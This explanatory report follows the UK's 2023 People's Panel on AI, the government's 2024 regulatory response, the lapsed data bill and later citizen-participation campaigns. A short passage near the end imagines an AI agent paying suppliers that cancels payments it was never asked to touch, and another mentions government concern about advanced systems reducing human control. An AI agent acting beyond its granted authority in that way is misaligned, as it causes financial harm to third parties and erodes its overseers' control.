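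Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* said that the panel had shown the "feasibility, utility and value" of this kind of public review. The group has a good case on feasibility, because the organisers went from design to delivery in six weeks and people who had known little about AI produced a coherent list by the end of the week. Officials who say that technology moves too fast for public deliberation (a structured process in which people hear evidence, discuss it and reach considered recommendations) now need to account for this example. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had feared that the speed would not do deliberation justice, but she told a later discussion, reported by Connected by Data, that she had kept to its principles and was trying to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere.

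The panel is much weaker as evidence of what the public thinks. Even if the lottery had drawn its 11 members at random from the whole country, there would have been nearly a one-in-three chance that none of them held a view shared by a tenth of the public. The actual members were volunteers from an opt-in list, and all lived in England. Balancing the group by age or ethnicity helps, but it cannot correct for differences between people who volunteer to spend four days discussing AI and people who don't.

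Davies (2023) argued in *People's Panel on AI* that deliberation goes deeper than polling. That is probably true, because panel members had time to question experts and change their minds, but a poll is still the better way to find out how many people hold an opinion. The organisers partly accepted this in the panel's chapter of the AI Fringe report, which Connected by Data edited. The chapter acknowledges that no single group can speak for the whole public and that members did not agree on everything.

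The organisers may also have influenced the results. Tennison and Davies wrote in *Let's give people power over AI* that one of the panel's set tasks was to imagine how people might be involved in future decisions about AI. Members had also attended a session on the case for public involvement. Their recommendations for more of it are therefore less striking. The question about starting from the good of society is better evidence of the panel's independence, because members themselves put it to the speakers at a Fringe event.

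Tennison and Davies also said that fear was the main emotion at the start, and that members became more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. One member said that understanding had moved her towards hope, although another was "still on the fence". The starting point was less clear than they suggest, because the words members chose at the Zoom meeting included "curious", "intrigued" and "potential" as well as "frightened" and "nervous". To measure the change, the organisers would have needed to ask everyone the same questions before and after, and preferably a similar group that had not attended.

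Most of the praise came from people who had organised the panel or chosen to hear it. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told members that theirs was the most important event of his week, and that some of their points were already part of the debate. An independent evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" before it had finished. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for the evaluation, had also supported the panel and sat on its advisory group. These connections don't make the praise insincere, but action by a government department on one of the recommendations would be stronger evidence that the panel was useful.

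Two members, Janet Wiegold and Sharif Hassan, went on to open techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, and others joined discussions about AI in schools. In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the group called for future summits to run a similar review alongside the main event, for sponsors to pay for it, and for decision-makers to use the results.

Margaret Colling, another member, told the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference in March 2024 that she would never have expected to have "any cohesive opinions" on such a technical subject. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* reported that McLean told the same conference she knew of no consultation process that gave citizens meaningful engagement on such matters. Four months earlier, participants in her own roundtable at Bletchley Park had recognised the need to hear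 from the public.

The panel had asked to continue, and its members were meeting every month on Zoom. Connected by Data had not planned for this and committed staff time only until the end of that March, while it looked for sponsors.

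## What did the government decide, and what has changed since?

Donelan announced the government's response to the consultation in a written statement to Parliament on 6 February 2024. The government kept the white paper's plan for existing regulators to apply five principles without a legal duty to do so. It offered the regulators £10 million and told central departments to publish details of the algorithms they used. Connected by Data got some of what it wanted on the public sector's own use of AI, a little on funding, and almost nothing on public participation.

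### The demands one by one

Connected by Data had said that regulators lacked the legal power to carry out the plan. Most respondents to the consultation's question on this supported a duty to have due regard to the principles, and about a third wanted other targeted laws. The UK Government replied that it still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but would first evaluate whether the duty was necessary. It promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, but gave no completion date. It also asked 14 regulators, including Ofgem and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and to compare the skills they had with those they needed. These plans could help outsiders spot a weak regulator, but would not give that regulator any new power to investigate a company.

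The £10 million was for training, research and practical tools. It replaced the shared pool of experts that the white paper had suggested, because regulators had asked for skills in their own fields. An equal split would have given each of the 14 regulators about £714,000. The same announcement included £80 million for nine AI research hubs. The Open Data Institute, Tennison's former employer, welcomed the extra funding but called it "significantly less than required" to prepare regulators for the risks.

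The government mostly described what it was already doing on public participation. A Public Insights team studied the attitudes of the public and affected communities, and officials used the findings to keep policy in line with public values. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had also chaired a roundtable with citizens during London Tech Week. Participants at the civil society roundtables had suggested "co-creation" with marginalised communities, an idea close to Connected by Data's co-design. The government recorded the suggestion in an annex but did not commit to it. It planned a new steering committee of government representatives and key regulators to coordinate AI regulation, but did not require anyone to respond to the public's recommendations or follow them.

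The government invited civil society groups to comment on its register of AI risks and its plan for evaluating the framework, so they would keep supplying evidence, but it did not give them the stronger role in holding organisations to account that Connected by Data wanted. Over half of those who answered said that existing ways to challenge AI harms were inadequate, and roundtable participants strongly supported an AI ombudsman. The government said it would keep studying who should be liable for harm, but it announced neither an ombudsman nor a way to complain on behalf of a group.

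Connected by Data made the most progress on the public sector's own use of AI. The government had piloted the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use algorithms in decisions. It then made the form compulsory for central departments, in stages during 2024, and planned to extend it to other public bodies. However, the Open Data Institute noticed that ministers seemed to have dropped earlier plans to put the standard into law, and asked how anyone would enforce it. A month later, Connected by Data reported that departments had published only a few of these forms.

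None of these decisions can be traced to Connected by Data's submission. Officials summarised the submissions by theme, using words such as "many" and "some", so readers cannot tell which submissions influenced them. They named only respondents who had used the online survey and agreed to publication. Connected by Data is not on the list, but neither are some much larger organisations that responded, so its absence does not mean that officials ignored it. The Public Law Project and others had also campaigned for a register of public algorithms, and the pilot was already over.

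### What business and data specialists wanted

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which lobbies for employers, asked ministers to drop the statutory duty. In its consultation response, the CBI argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that regulators already had strong mandates. It proposed an "AI Governance Hub" that would coordinate regulators but have no enforcement powers. It also wanted a sixth principle, on growth, and opposed a general requirement to tell people when an organisation is using AI.

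The CBI and Connected by Data agreed that regulators needed more money. Businesses worried that an understaffed regulator would be slow to approve new products, while the campaigners worried that it would miss harm. Both also wanted a regular place in the process, beyond answering consultations. The CBI wanted a permanent forum where firms could raise problems with several regulators at once.

The Open Data Institute took a position between the two. It accepted the government's principles on condition that regulators and policymakers got enough funding and training. It mainly asked for a sixth principle on data, because an AI system depends on the quality of its data and outsiders need to know what that data is. It mentioned participatory data governance as one way to build trust, and said that statutory powers and redress needed more attention. Connected by Data was less willing to accept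 the framework on those terms, since a well-funded regulator can still ignore the people a system affects.

The government kept its five principles and did not add growth or data to them. The CBI came closest to getting what it asked for, because ministers postponed the duty, kept coordination inside government and did not create a new enforcement body. All three organisations had asked for better-resourced regulators, which is another reason not to attribute the £10 million to any one organisation's influence.

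### The case for waiting

Ministers had some good reasons for their caution. Nearly all respondents agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles, and half thought the plan struck the right balance between innovation and risk. The competition regulator had already reviewed the market for foundation models, and the data protection regulator had updated its guidance on fairness, both without a duty to do so. A duty to have due regard would have made every regulator consider the principles, but it would not have provided staff or investigative powers, so it made sense to look for the gaps first.

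The UK Government argued that early rules for the most capable models might miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle useful products. It said it would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough and it had found rules that would reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation. It also set out how such rules might work, with thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model and on tests of what the model can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening an approach that had begun as "light-touch".

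The argument from uncertainty is weaker for ordinary uses of AI. In the government's fictional example, an accountancy firm rejects a job applicant, Ms Smith, because the recruitment tool it bought is discriminatory. The tool's maker built it on another company's model, which was trained on biased employment records. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it is the company least able to find or fix the fault. Ministers could already explain this problem, but they still had to decide who should be responsible for it, and further advances in AI would not settle that question.

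### The data bill that fell

While putting off a law on AI, the government was trying to pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. The bill would have given organisations more legal grounds for fully automating significant decisions about people. The government said the existing rules were confusing and discouraged responsible use of the technology. People would still have been able to learn about a decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

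Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a collection of briefings, explains why the group opposed these changes. It argued that the bill weakened people's rights for small and unproven economic gains. Most small firms were already exempt from the most expensive parts of data protection law, and the largest would still have to follow European rules for their European customers. The European Commission might also decide that British protections were no longer good enough for data to flow freely from the EU. The group said this was the only bill of that Parliament directly relevant to AI regulation, and that parts of it conflicted with the white paper.

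The group also cited the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software. The example was relevant even though Horizon was not an AI system, because people had been unable to prove that a computer was wrong, and Connected by Data thought the bill would make such errors harder to prove.

The group started organising early, with a workshop for civil society in September 2022 and an event in Parliament that December. In May 2023, Tennison gave evidence to the MPs examining the bill. The group also convened the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which shared briefings and planned joint action. In late November 2023, days before a Commons debate, the government added about 240 amendments, including one that would have let the benefits department monitor claimants' bank accounts. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties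 group that investigates automation in the welfare system, led more than 40 organisations, including Connected by Data, in demanding that ministers scrap the plan.

The bill was still in the House of Lords when Sunak called a general election for July 2024. In the wash-up, the few days before Parliament dissolves, the parties agree which unfinished bills to pass quickly. They left this one out, so it lapsed. Connected by Data told its supporters that the network had ensured "sufficient opposition to see it dropped". That is plausible, since strongly opposed bills are harder to agree on quickly. But the group was judging its own campaign, and the government would have had more time to pass the bill without an early election.

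The victory on automated decisions did not last long. Labour's replacement for the old bill, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, also allows wholly automated decisions on most legal grounds, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Its safeguards are much like those in the old bill and apply only to data subjects. Connected by Data had proposed extending them to everyone a decision affects.

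### Regulation under Labour

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) listed the main laws that govern how organisations use data, including in AI: data protection law, parts of the Digital Economy Act and rules for particular sectors such as health. The list included no general AI act. The government said it wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and asked whether data law needed "more fundamental reform".

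This was a call for evidence, open for eight weeks until 9 September 2026. The government asked how organisations handle automated decisions and whether their approach would still work as technology advances. It mainly wanted evidence from organisations that develop or use these systems, but it also invited individuals and civil society groups to describe the systems' effects. On the response form, it asked whether respondents develop, deploy, operate, buy or support AI systems. There was no box for people about whom a system had made a decision, so they would have to tick "none of the above" or "other".

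### Near and remote risks in 2026

The distinction Connected by Data made in 2023 between near-term harms and remote risks has become harder to maintain. In February 2024 the UK Government listed "autonomy risks" alongside misuse and harms to society. These included the possibility that advanced systems might reduce human control, and the government noted that people disagreed about how likely autonomy risks were. By July 2026, in its call for evidence on data law, the government was asking how organisations define, control and record the authority they give to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

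If a company let an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the agent cancelled payments nobody had asked it to touch, the suppliers would lose money even though they never chose to use the system. This would be far less serious than human extinction, but it would be both a small failure of control and an everyday harm. The government was right to prepare for such failures.

Automated decisions continued to cause more familiar problems. In February 2024, an internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions found bias in a system that chose which claims to check for fraud when people applied for advance payments of universal credit, a welfare benefit. The system wrongly selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others. The public learned of the analysis in December 2024, after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project. The department said a member of staff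 always made the final decision, but an unjustified investigation can still delay money a claimant needs.

Nobody has the figures to say which kind of harm is greater. In its 2026 call for evidence, the government was still asking organisations which risks to individuals they saw most often. The benefits department investigated a system it ran, and outsiders depended on what it released. If a company's agent went wrong, outsiders would depend on the company in much the same way. Connected by Data's proposals for published assessments, and for regulators who can examine the evidence behind them, would be useful in both situations. The group could have argued for them without contrasting near-term harms with remote ones.

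### The public's place, and the group's last years

In *Critical AI literacy for all* (June 2025), Davies drafted an open letter asking Keir Starmer's government to help everyone understand AI's effects on society, and not only train students and workers to use it. The letter cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of people felt that decisions about AI represented their views and values. Its 70 signatories, including three members of the People's Panel, also asked for a meeting. The government replied that officials would be in touch to arrange one, according to Connected by Data's *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025). Connected by Data warned that recent changes of ministers might delay it.

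Campaigners were still asking for a permanent public body in 2026. After a day of discussions among 99 people from different sectors, the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The assembly would have proper resources and a continuing role for those most affected, including children. The university addressed its recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments, which suggests neither had yet set up anything similar.

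Civil society organisations had some presence at the international summits that followed Bletchley Park. Creative Commons' *CC at the AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records that the organisation took part in Paris in February 2025 and planned to attend in Delhi a year later. Having such organisations at a summit is different from bringing in members of the public chosen by lottery. When the United Nations consulted on its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Connected by Data's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for space for public engagement and the "visible presence of citizens affected by AI", and offered the organisation's own 2023 panel as the precedent.

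The group and its partners now want a "citizens' track" in global AI governance. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a plan to link community assemblies to international talks through a "docking point", so that people could exchange views with negotiators and not just submit them. Davies (2026), in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, announced a workshop in Geneva on how to set up the track for the UN dialogue and for the 2027 AI summit, also in Geneva.

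In Britain, Connected by Data has turned towards helping public bodies involve people in their own projects. *Data and AI public engagement* (Freeguard, 2026) invited public servants, researchers and campaigners to the sixteenth meeting of a network where they could discuss common problems in private. In March 2026 the group held a conference in Manchester on power and participation in public technology. Connected by Data plans to close in 2027, the year of the Geneva summit.
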